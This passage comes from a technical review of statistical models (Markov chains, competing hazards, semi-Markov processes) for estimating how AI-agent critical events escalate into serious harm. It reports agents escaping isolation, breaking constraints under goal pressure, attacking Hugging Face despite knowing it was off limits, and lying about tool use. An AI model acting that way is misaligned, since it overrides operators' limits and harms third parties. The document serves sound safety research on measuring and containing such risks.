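*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly real runs from twelve public datasets. The state in its models is the kind of action the agent took last, which gives between 7 and 43 states. Features based on these states scored up to 94% at predicting task failure, on the same measure as the predictor that never saw the run. Some of this may again reflect which tasks are hard, since the datasets contain many different tasks. On one customer-service benchmark, a single diagram covered every sequence of actions by four language models. This suggests that an agent's tools and instructions largely determine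 which actions can follow which, though the language models could still differ in how often they take each path.

In both of these studies, failure means an unsolved task. An analyst could add serious harm as a third ending, but adding one to each count would then distort the estimated risk of harm. Suppose that a chain has five transient states, that agents visited each of them 200 times, and that no run caused harm. The added ones alone would put the estimated probability of harm at 1/208, or about 0.5%, per step and almost 4% over a run of eight steps.

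### Completion, safe stopping and escape

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a model in which an agent's run can end in three ways. At each attempt, the agent can complete its task within the limits its operator has set, stop safely, or escape those limits. Stopping safely means declaring the task impossible or asking a person for help, then taking no further action. If none of these happens, the agent tries again, until it has used up its *budget*, the number of attempts allowed. A run that uses up its budget without ending in one of these three ways is censored.

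Let s, g and e be the hazards per attempt of completion, safe stopping and escape, and let h be their sum. An escape at attempt t requires that the run has survived t − 1 attempts, which has a probability of (1 − h)^(t−1), and that it then escapes, with probability e. Adding this up over a budget of K attempts gives the probability of an escape:

F(K) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

With an unlimited budget this becomes e/h, the discrete version of the rule for competing transition rates. The table shows three cases.

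| e | s | g | Escape within 10 attempts | Escape eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 44.6% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.5% | 10% |

The first two rows are Bouke's examples, which he gives as 0.092 and 0.446, although the formula produces 0.0915 for the first. Each agent is as likely to escape as to finish, but the second does one or the other much sooner, so a test with ten attempts makes it look almost five times as dangerous. The third row adds safe stopping to the first agent, which reduces the risk by less than a third within ten attempts but by four-fifths in the long run. A short test would therefore greatly underestimate the value of teaching agents to give up.

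The formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. For the first agent, a 5% limit allows five attempts. This assumes that the hazards stay constant and that the agent does not behave differently when it knows its budget.

Bouke splits the escape hazard into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent attempts something outside its limits and b is the probability that such an attempt succeeds because the surrounding system fails to block it. Training mainly affects a, while isolation and permissions mainly affect b. The factors are not fully separate, since an agent may try more often in a system that offers more opportunities.

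Bouke cites two studies that measured both attempts and successes. In one, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In the other, by Ivanov, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%). The two models had similar attempt rates, but the first succeeded in more than three times as large a share of its runs.

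*The Missing Boundary* (2026) instead isolates the agent's side. Researchers put agents under strong pressure to reach a goal, gave them a chance to take an unsafe action, and weakened their original constraints. The agents broke the limits in 62% of runs. This fell to 0% when the researchers restored the original constraints but kept the same tools and opportunity. Nothing in the test environment blocked the unsafe action, so the drop came entirely from a change in *a*.

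### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

Bouke also audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents, all published between January 2025 and September 2026, to find out whether anyone could estimate these hazards from them. In 20 of the incidents, agents had an effect outside their permitted limits. Nineteen involved an open internet connection from an environment that was meant to be isolated. In six, the agents could not complete their tasks within their limits, and nine reports do not make clear whether they could. In 13 incidents the agent continued instead of stopping, and five reports do not mention stopping.

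Reports need to separate attempts to stop from actual stops, as one incident shows. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. From outcomes alone, this agent would seem to have no tendency to stop. Bouke calculates that, in OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task on their message board if no model had ever solved it. This is consistent with the Markov model, since agents that cannot complete a task have more chances to escape. But the ratio compares tasks, and the number of attempts behind it is unknown.

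The evaluations are a more promising source because researchers can record everything that happens in them. The table shows how many of the 102 provide what the estimate needs.

| What the estimate needs | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes or broken specifications recorded | 87 | 0 |
| Safe stopping recorded as a separate outcome | 26 | 11 |
| Step-by-step records released | 20 | 6 |
| Blocked attempts distinguished from successful ones | 11 | 12 |
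| Running out of budget distinguished from failure | 10 | 10 |

Each gap prevents a different part of the calculation. Without step-by-step records, an evaluation gives only the share of runs that escaped within its own budget, and the examples with ten attempts show that this share is little help in estimating results for other budgets. If researchers count agents that ran out of attempts as failures, nobody can tell how many agents were still active at each attempt, and that number is the denominator of every hazard. The evaluations also use 17 units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time, and 90 do not state whether the agent knew its budget.

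The most complete evaluation, Xu and Wu's study of 840 runs, recorded both blocked and successful attempts and distinguished runs that exhausted their budgets from runs that failed, but it did not record safe stopping.

The exact counts are uncertain because a second reader agreed with the original coding of the evaluations only 50–80% of the time, depending on the question. A third review then rechecked 50 of the evaluations. Bouke reports that even if every unclear case were resolved in the evaluations' favour, none would have all the necessary data. His questions are biased towards what his own model requires. He has tried the estimation program only on a small trial run, so the paper contains no measured hazards for a real agent.

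Other researchers have fitted parts of such a model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates how likely an agent is to claim a reward at each step, given that it has not done so yet, and treats runs that reach step 20 as censored. This probability, the hazard, can differ at every step, but the model has only one kind of ending. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats correct and incorrect answers as competing outcomes and measures exposure by the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model has produced. Its fitted probabilities match the pooled data better than the data for separate difficulty levels. For one model with a large token budget, they are too high on the easiest questions and too low on the hardest. Pooling an agent's runs could likewise hide differences in risk between tasks.

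### From a broken rule to serious harm

SafetyDrift's violations and Bouke's escapes are closer to critical events than to serious incidents, because they can happen without anyone being seriously harmed. The two models can therefore help estimate how often critical events begin, but both end where escalation would start. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* is less relevant, because most unsolved tasks harm no one.

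The 186 violations in SafetyDrift can't provide an upper limit on the escalation probability either. They took place in a simulation with invented data, where no real person's data could leak, so the absence of harm is not evidence about what would happen elsewhere. If 186 real violations had passed without serious harm, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.6%. Among Bouke's incidents, 20 out of 22 had an effect outside the agent's limits, but this share can't be used to estimate b or the escalation probability, since people seldom write reports about attempts that the system blocked.

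To estimate the probability of escalation, an analyst would have to make escape a transient state and record what happened next. Bouke suggests this extension, and his proposed reporting standard includes a field for any detection, recovery or stop after an escape. What agents did next varied across his incidents. Google's Gemini stopped all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real, and a research model at Anthropic ended its attack when it realised that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that the company was off limits and carried on. What an agent does after crossing a limit may depend on whether it believes the target is real, and a simulated test would have difficulty reproducing that belief.

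## The memoryless assumption and the time spent in a state

The memoryless assumption combines two claims about a system that is now in state i. The first is that the path doesn't matter, so the states the system passed through earlier have no effect on what it does next. The second is that duration doesn't matter, so a system that has been in state i for ten hours has the same prospects as one that has just arrived. In symbols, for any times s and t:

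P(j at time s + t | i at time s, and everything before s) = P(j at time s + t | i at time s)

*Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Butler and Johnson, 1995), a NASA tutorial for design engineers, states that how a system reached its current state is irrelevant to its future. The memoryless assumption also requires that the time already spent in a state has no effect on how much longer the system stays there. Let S(t) be the probability that the system stays in the state for at least t hours. Then S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t), and the exponential distribution is the only continuous distribution of waiting times that satisfies this equation.

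A system can violate the claim about the path and satisfy the one about duration, or the reverse. If models trained during the Hugging Face incident were more likely to break out of a rebuilt server, the path mattered, even if each model's rate of breaking out was constant. If an attacker needs six hours to copy a large file, the chance of finishing soon depends on how long the copying has run, which violates the claim about duration whatever happened before the copying began. A test does not always show which claim failed. SafetyDrift's data failed a test that used the previous risk level, but that level shows both where the run had been and whether it had just entered its current level.

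### When harm takes a fixed time

In the four-state example, an event in state U has an unresolved effect outside the developer's systems. Harm occurs at a rate of 0.1 per hour and containment at 0.4 per hour, so the mean time to harm would be 10 hours, and to containment 2.5 hours, if the other outcome could not occur. Harm comes first in 20% of cases.

Suppose instead that harm always takes exactly 10 hours, perhaps because the agents have to finish a long computation, while the time to containment stays exponentially distributed. Harm then comes first only if staff have not contained the event within 10 hours, and the probability of that is e^(−10/2.5), or 1.8%. The table compares this case with two others that have the same mean times.

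| Time to harm | Time to containment | Harm comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 10 hours | Exponential, mean 2.5 hours | 20% |
| Exactly 10 hours | Exponential, mean 2.5 hours | 1.8% |
| Exponential, mean 10 hours | Exactly 2.5 hours | 22% |
| 6 minutes or 19.9 hours, equally likely | Exponential, mean 2.5 hours | 48% |

Mean times alone therefore do not determine the escalation probability. When containment time is exponential, the probability that harm comes first is the average of e^(−0.4H) over the distribution of H, the time to harm in hours. This function falls steeply at first and then flattens, so harm times below the mean raise the average more than times equally far above the mean lower it. The probability is lowest for a given mean when harm always takes the same time. If nearly all cases are very fast and a few are extremely slow, the probability can approach 100%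 while the mean stays at 10 hours.

The distribution of containment times matters much less, because harm in the third row can occur at any moment. If harm were rarer, at 0.001 per hour, exponential and fixed containment times would both give a probability of harm of about 0.25%. Analysts should therefore focus on the distribution of harm times, especially when harm requires several steps that take time.

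Counting outcomes avoids part of the problem. If harm takes exactly 10 hours and 1,000 events enter U, about 18 end in harm and 982 in containment, after a total of 2,454 hours. Dividing each count by the total hours gives rates of 0.0075 per hour for harm and 0.4 per hour for containment, and a chain with these rates gives the correct 1.8%. The analyst would get 20% only by deriving each rate from a separate estimate of the mean time, for example by asking one expert how long an attack takes and another how long a response takes.

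But the chain with the correct total would still make other predictions incorrectly. If staff became half as fast, it would predict harm in 3.6% of cases, when the true figure would be 13.5%. For an event that has already spent nine hours in U, it would still predict a 1.8% chance of harm, when the true chance is 67% because harm will occur in an hour unless staff act first.

### How a mixed population produces a falling hazard

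The hazard of leaving a state can appear to fall over time even when it stays constant for each event. Suppose that half of all critical events are easy to resolve and leave their state at a rate of 2 per hour, while the other half are hard and leave at 0.2 per hour. Staff cannot tell them apart. The table shows what happens to the events that are still open.

| Hours since the start | Easy cases among those still open | Average exit rate per hour |
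|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.07% | 0.20 |

Each event has a constant exit rate, but the average rate among the events still in the state falls over time because those with high rates leave first. *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) explains the fall in the same way, by showing that the share of cases with low failure rates grows with time.

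A mixture also affects forecasts during an event. If serious harm occurs at a rate of 0.1 per hour in both kinds of event, 5% of the easy events and 50% of the hard ones end in serious harm, or 27.5% overall. An event that is still open after two hours is almost certainly a hard one and has about a 49% chance of ending in serious harm. A chain that merges the two kinds would still give 27.5%.

Whether the hazard really falls within each case can also affect what operators should do. If an agent's hazard of failure falls during every run, restarting an agent that has worked well for two hours returns it to the most dangerous part of the run. If each task instead has a constant hazard that depends on its difficulty, restarting the same task doesn't change its hazard.

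### The half-life of AI agents

METR measures an AI agent's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human needs to complete the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents have a constant hazard of failure per minute of this human working time. The time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

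Ord explained this by proposing that a long task consists of many parts and that failing any of them fails the whole task. On this theory, an agent's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord considered the fit about as good as that of METR's own curve, which has two parameters instead of one, but he compared them only by eye and called for a formal test.

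Humans didn't fit the constant-hazard pattern. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that is the figure for 6 hours. The prediction for 12 hours, or eight half-lives, is about 0.4%, so the human data depart from a constant hazard even more than he says.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a *Weibull distribution*, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is:

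S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1) over time. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k did not clearly change with a model's size or accuracy.

This persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) concludes that agents' hazards probably fall during a task and estimates their k at about 0.6. The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds if its hazard were constant, but only on tasks of up to about 3 seconds if k = 0.6. On four-hour tasks, its success rate would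 be 6% with a constant hazard and 20% with k = 0.6.

Neither the Weibull curve nor METR's curve reliably estimates the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time. Hamilton found that the two fit about equally well, each fitting seven of the models better, but according to Ord their estimates differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. He also points out that the longer tasks in METR's data tend to be harder, so the effect of length is difficult to separate from that of difficulty.

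### Repeated runs of the same task

Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that tasks might differ in their hazard per minute, which would make the average hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within each task. Zhao (2026) generalizes this objection in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Many curves of success against task length, including any Weibull curve with k below 1, can arise from a mixture of tasks whose hazards are all constant or all rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, which would suggest a strongly falling hazard.

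Repeating each task provides the missing information. Zhao gives each task its own difficulty Z, so that its probability of success is e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where k now describes the hazard within a task. If two runs of the same task are independent, the probability that both succeed is:

e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(ct/s)^k), where c = 2^(1/k)

Succeeding twice on a task of length t is therefore as likely as succeeding once on a task c times as long. With a constant hazard, c is 2, because two one-hour runs carry the same total hazard as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a two-hour run carries more hazard than the first, so two one-hour runs carry less total hazard than one two-hour run and c is below 2. If the hazard falls, c is above 2. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty leaves c unchanged, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

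In one of Zhao's example curves, single runs succeed half the time at a certain task length. At that length, two runs would both succeed in 33% of cases if k were 0.8, 36% if k were 1 and 43% if k were 2. The curve for single runs is the same for all three values of k.

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses, though failing to detect a fall is weaker than evidence against one. For the five most capable models in the older release, the intervals from runs in separate batches all lay on the side of a rising hazard. A constant hazard would give a 1/k of 1, and the estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54).

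The result is less clear for the newer release. Only five of its ten most capable models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals on the side of a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, none of the ten models had such an interval.

Zhao also cites similar evidence from a study by Merlet Echavarría. It found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which one run succeeds half the time. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

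These results depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. Runs that share a fault, such as a server problem, have the same outcome more often than independent runs would, which makes the hazard appear to rise. Zhao used separate batches to reduce this bias, but a fault that affects several batches would still bias the estimates. The method also treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a longer one. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for an agent as one-hour tasks, for reasons unrelated to how long it has been working, the estimates would look the same as if the hazard were rising. Zhao recommends testing agents on nested versions of the same task, with several runs at each length.

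The evidence therefore supports neither a constant nor a falling hazard within tasks. It also can't provide transition rates for a model of escalation, because METR's data record whether a run succeeded, not whether it caused harm, and measure tasks in human working time. An agent might do an hour of human work in five minutes.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* measures the hazard at each agent step, which is the chance that an agent that has waited so far claims a small reward instead of continuing to wait for a larger one. In about 6.2% of 84,540 runs, the agent claimed the small reward at the first step. In the remaining runs, the hazard averaged only about 0.7% per step, but its pattern over time differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early peak, and two other models had two peaks.

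The odds of claiming the reward at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult. Some of the fall in the average hazard therefore probably comes from mixing models and roles. Giving in to a small temptation is also a poor proxy for causing serious harm.

### Adding states and stages

When the memoryless assumption fails on an important path, the simplest fix is to split the state, as with the rebuilt server in the Hugging Face case. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) describes a similar refinement for an automated attack on a web server, which splits "under attack" into three states for bypassing defences, downloading the malicious program and installing it.

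Splitting a state requires records that show which of the new states each case was in, and it leaves fewer cases for estimating each rate. A discrete-time chain with five transient states and two endings has 30 probabilities to estimate, because each of the five rows has seven entries that must sum to one. If the next move also depends on the previous state, there are up to 25 rows and 150 probabilities to estimate.

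Extra states can also represent the effect of duration. To make harm take a more predictable time, the analyst divides the way to harm into m stages in a row, each with an exponential waiting time of 10/m hours on average. The mean stays at 10 hours while the standard deviation falls to 10/√m. If staff can contain the event at 0.4 per hour in every stage, the probability of harm is:

((m/10)/(m/10 + 0.4))^m

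| Stages | Standard deviation of time to harm | Harm comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 20% |
| 2 | 7.1 hours | 11% |
| 5 | 4.5 hours | 5.3% |
| 10 | 3.2 hours | 3.5% |
| 50 | 1.4 hours | 2.1% |

As the number of stages grows, the result approaches the 1.8% for a fixed delay. To represent a falling hazard, the analyst instead lets each case enter one of several parallel branches with different rates, as in the mixture of easy and hard events. Both designs are *phase-type* models, in which the waiting time is how long a small Markov chain takes to reach an absorbing state. The stages need not correspond to anything real. The whole model remains a continuous-time Markov chain, so the forward equations and matrix inversion still work.

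Choosing the stages requires individual waiting times, because total hours give only a mean. With enough data, the square of the mean divided by the variance gives a suitable number of stages in a row. The recorded times to harm, however, are a biased sample, because containment stops the slow cases before they cause harm. If harm takes either 6 minutes or 19.9 hours, with equal probability, more than 99.9% of the recorded cases of harm will have taken 6 minutes. The analyst has to include the contained events as censored observations, for which it is known only that harm would have taken longer than staff took to stop them. This correction fails if staff respond faster to the events closest to causing harm.

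### Semi-Markov processes

In a *semi-Markov process*, as in a Markov chain, a system that enters state i has a fixed probability of moving next to each other state, but the length of its stay in i can follow any distribution. In Kreidl's version, that distribution can also depend on the next state. The future depends only on the new state at the moment of a move, but between moves it also depends on how long the system has been in that state.

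With the fixed 10-hour delay, 1.8% of cases in U move to S, always after 10 hours, and the other 98.2% move to C sooner. Since 10% of critical events reach U, the overall escalation probability is 0.18% instead of 2%. This calculation uses only the probabilities of the moves, which form what Kreidl calls the embedded Markov chain. If conditions stay the same, an analyst can therefore estimate the eventual escalation probability from counts of moves alone. Waiting times are needed to find the probability of harm within four hours, or the probability for an event that is already nine hours old.

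Trivedi and Geist (1983) called the assumption of exponential waiting times "intolerable" for computer systems that must almost never fail. The models they reviewed use a semi-Markov process or a simulation to represent how faults are handled. Waiting times in AI incidents may be just as far from exponential, since a monitor might run every hour and a response team might start work at nine in the morning.

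A semi-Markov model needs data on when each case entered and left each state, and which state it moved to next. It is also harder to use when staff cannot see the current state. With exponential waiting times, they can update the probability of each state whenever a new alert arrives. Kreidl points out that this standard method generally fails for semi-Markov processes, because alerts rarely coincide with moves between states, and the probabilities then depend on the unknown time since the last move.

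Boyd's NASA tutorial, *An Introduction to Markov Modeling*, recommends the simplest type of model that is good enough for the system, because complex models are harder to specify and make errors more likely.

### Testing whether a repair is needed

An analyst can check the claim about duration by dividing the stays in a state into time bands and calculating the rate of leaving in each. With 100 events from the mixture of easy and hard cases, about 52 would leave during the first hour, over a combined 67 hours of exposure, and the other 48 would leave later, over 208 hours. The rates are 0.78 and 0.23 per hour, and a constant rate would almost never produce such a large difference. With only ten events in the same proportions, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large in roughly 7% of cases, so the test would be inconclusive.

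Even a small sample can reveal an extreme pattern. If stays in a state are exponentially distributed with a mean of two hours, each has a 19% chance of lasting between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, and the chance that four out of four do is about 0.1%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence against an exponential distribution if the analyst chose the range after seeing the data, but four stays this similar would be a good reason to look for a fixed delay.

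The analyst can check the claim about the path by comparing cases that reached the same state by different routes, or by applying the Akaike criterion, as the program TraceToChain does. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the records into separate groups if either of TraceToChain's two checks fails. For agents, type of task would be a natural first grouping. If the hazard is constant within each group, its fall in the combined data came from mixing the groups, and the model needs no stages.

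A real critical event happens only once, so developers cannot compare repeated runs of it. In tests, however, they can restart an agent many times from the same saved point just after it has crossed a limit. If some saved points nearly always lead to simulated harm and others almost never do, the points differ in ways that the Markov model's states should record.

The invented record of 40 critical events contains only four visits to U and no serious incident, so it provides almost no information about how long harm takes. The analyst could not use any statistical test on this record to choose between the 20% and the 1.8%. The analyst would have to find out what agents must do to cause the harm and how long each step takes, and then calculate the escalation probability for several plausible distributions.

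## Rates that change as systems learn and operators adapt

### A memoryless chain whose rates depend on the date

Transition rates can change over time even when the memoryless assumption holds. In a *time-inhomogeneous chain*, the rates depend on the date or the time of day, but not on how long an event has been in its current state. Suppose staff contain events faster by day than by night. Two events in the same state at 3 pm are still equally likely to end by 4 pm, even if one began at noon and the other at 2:55 pm. In a semi-Markov process, by contrast, the rates depend on the time already spent in the state.

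An analyst cannot always tell from records whether a falling rate depends on an event's age or on the time since the model's release. If every event began on the day of release, the two are always equal. To separate them, the analyst needs events that began on different dates.

The forward equation keeps its form, with a rate matrix that depends on time:

dp/dt = pQ(t)

With constant rates, the solution was p(0)e^(Qt). It is tempting to replace Qt with the integral of the rates:

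p(t) = p(0) exp(∫ Q(s) ds), where the integral runs from 0 to t

*Embedding of Markov matrices for d ⩽ 4* (2023) gives this solution for matrices that commute, so that Q(s)Q(u) = Q(u)Q(s) for any two times s and u. *Unified Discrete Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2024) notes that the matrices commute if, for example, all rates rise and fall in the same proportion. The chain then behaves like one with constant rates whose clock speeds up or slows down.

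If only some rates change, the order of the changes usually matters. In the four-state example, a critical event (K) can have an effect outside the developer's systems (U). That effect can become a serious incident (S) unless staff contain it first (C), which they do at a rate of 0.4 per hour. The table compares this constant containment rate with two that vary over time but have the same average over four hours.

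| Rate from U to C, per hour | S by 4 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.4 throughout | 1.50% |
| 0 for two hours, then 0.8 | 1.84% |
| 0.8 for two hours, then 0 | 1.31% |

The correct solution is p(0)e^(2Q₁)e^(2Q₂), whereas the exponential of the integrated rates would give 1.50% for all three. If the rates change continuously, the analyst can divide the period into short intervals and treat the rates as constant within each. Part of the advantage in the last row is a delay, since 3.5% of events are still in U after four hours, compared with 1.7% in the row above.

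Changing rates can also explain records in which a move is possible in two steps but never in one, which no constant rate matrix can fit. Suppose a safeguard can fail only in the afternoon, and agents can exploit a failed safeguard only in the morning. Within a day, a system can go from working to failed or from failed to exploited, but never from working to exploited. *Embedding of Markov matrices for d ⩽ 4* analyses a three-state example of this kind and shows that it cannot arise with only two states. Daily checks of a monitor that is either on or off therefore can't reveal whether its rates changed during the day.

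### When critical events double every four months

Five critical events a year, each with a 2% chance of escalation, give a 9.5% annual risk of a serious incident. Suppose instead that events begin at a rate of five a year on 1 January and that this rate doubles every four months. With t in years, the rate is 5 × 8^t, and the expected number of events in the first year is:

∫ 5 × 8^t dt = 5 × (8 − 1)/ln 8 ≈ 16.8, where the integral runs from 0 to 1

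Multiplying by 2% gives 0.337 expected serious incidents, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.337), or 28.6%. Taking the exponential of the integrated rate gives an exact result here because only one rate changes.

The doubling time is invented, and the result assumes the escalation probability stays at 2%. If that probability halved every eight months, the risk for the year would be 16%. If it halved every four months, the two changes would cancel out, leaving the risk at 9.5%. A growing number of critical events therefore doesn't by itself show that serious incidents are becoming more likely.

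### Predicting a new model's failures from old conversations

When a developer replaces one model with another, many rates can change in a day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could forecast such changes from conversations with the previous model. They cut off each conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they measured how often each kind occurred in real use. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

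They compared the forecasts with the simple assumption that each of the previous model's rates would persist. A Markov chain with constant rates makes the same assumption. The table gives four of the results, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for information.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
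|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Between these two models, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation beat the assumption of constant rates for eight of those 11, but for only three of the other nine, and its average score over all 20 was slightly worse than with constant rates. It was much better at predicting direction, and across three releases it correctly predicted 12 of the 13 large rises and falls in content that OpenAI prohibits.

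The simulated environment caused more of the error than the old conversations did. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to messages from its own users in that environment, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that a perfectly faithful environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Forecasts were worse when the conversations were less similar to those in real use. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023–2024. WildChat's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, so its age may not fully explain the larger error.

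Simulating agents is harder because their next step depends on files and servers that have since changed. For about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a language model imitate the agent's tools. A second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time when the first model had aids such as the original code and records of earlier tool use. Guessing would give 50%. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

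The method could help estimate how often critical events will start after a new model is deployed, but it provides little information about how they develop. Most of the graded misbehaviours are not critical events, and the simulation of ChatGPT stops after one reply. The sample may also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

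### Drift between releases and wider permissions

Rates also change while the same model stays in use. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest differences came with new models. Users may have changed what they asked for, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, and the researchers couldn't separate the two causes.

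Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about reliability applies only to the configuration that produced it. They recommend repeating the affected tests if a developer changes the model, its tools or the documents it draws on. On a literal reading of their argument, a developer with twenty critical events a year and monthly updates would have fewer than two events per configuration, so the analyst has to assume that some rates carry over between configurations.

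Retraining can raise or lower a rate. Kharchenko and colleagues assumed lower failure rates after retraining as inputs to their availability model. In real figures from the study by Williams and colleagues, hateful content rose from 11 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1, fell to 18 with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 39 with GPT-5.4.

Wider permissions can make a new transition possible. If an agent has never been able to send email, even long records of its behavior contain no leaks by email. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in a model's capabilities.

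Bouke splits escapes into attempts and successes, which helps somewhat when rates change. Suppose an agent tries a forbidden action at 1% of its steps, and new permissions reduce the share of these attempts that its environment blocks from 99% to 90%. Successful attempts then rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of steps. An analyst with a log of blocked attempts could calculate this increase in advance, as long as the agent did not also try more often.

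### Reviewers who fall behind, tire or learn

In *regime-switching* models, rates switch at random between a few sets of values. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses one to study a service in which software decides most cases and sends the riskiest to human reviewers. The software switches between a stable regime and a drift regime according to a continuous-time Markov chain. During drift, errors cost twice as much for the same apparent risk. Drift begins at a rate of 0.05 per minute and ends at 0.2 per minute, so the software is in drift 20% of the time.

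The service has to choose how risky a case must be before a person reviews it. Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold rises as the queue grows, because each additional case delays the others. They also prove that the threshold falls during drift, as long as the extra harm from errors outweighs the extra crowding, so reviewers receive the most work when the software is least reliable.

Drift can create more review work than the reviewers can handle. In the paper's simulation, ten cases arrive each minute, and five reviewers each complete 1.2 cases a minute, or six in total. If safety requires people to review 40% of cases in the stable regime and 90% during drift, the average workload is five cases a minute. The reviewers can manage this, although the queue grows by about 15 cases in a five-minute spell of drift. If the software were in drift half the time, the average would be 6.5,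 and the queue would grow without limit unless the service broke its safety rule. The paper miscalculates the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, which would make this workload look sustainable.

In the simulation, the best policy had a severe error rate of 2.5%. A policy that responded to the queue but ignored drift had a rate of 4.7%, and a fixed threshold had 41%. However, the fixed threshold is a weak comparison. With that threshold, only 0.22 cases were waiting or under review on average, which implies people saw less than 3% of all cases although they had time for 60%.

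The same approach can represent staff becoming overloaded during a critical event. The analyst treats each combination of event state and staff regime (normal or overloaded) as a separate state, so the rates are constant again. Suppose staff contain events in U at 0.4 per hour normally but at 0.1 when overloaded, and harm occurs at 0.1 per hour in either case. If overload begins at 0.1 per hour and ends at 0.3, first-step equations give a 22% chance of harm for an event that enters U in normal conditions and 33% for one that enters during overload.

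Wang and Rachev assume that the service can always observe the software's current regime. Developers may have to infer drift from its effects, which requires a *hidden Markov model*, a chain whose state the observer cannot see directly. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) applies one to language models.

*Operating Imperfect AI* also assumes that reviewers never tire or make mistakes, and Wang and Rachev leave fatigue to future work. Fatigue would lower the containment rate during a long shift, while experience might raise it from one event to the next. OpenAI's staff let its agents continue after the alert in June 2026 but began stopping the test runs within hours of the alert on 19 July. Two alerts are too few to tell whether staff had learned from the earlier case or found the later alert more alarming because it concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure.

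### Warnings and pauses

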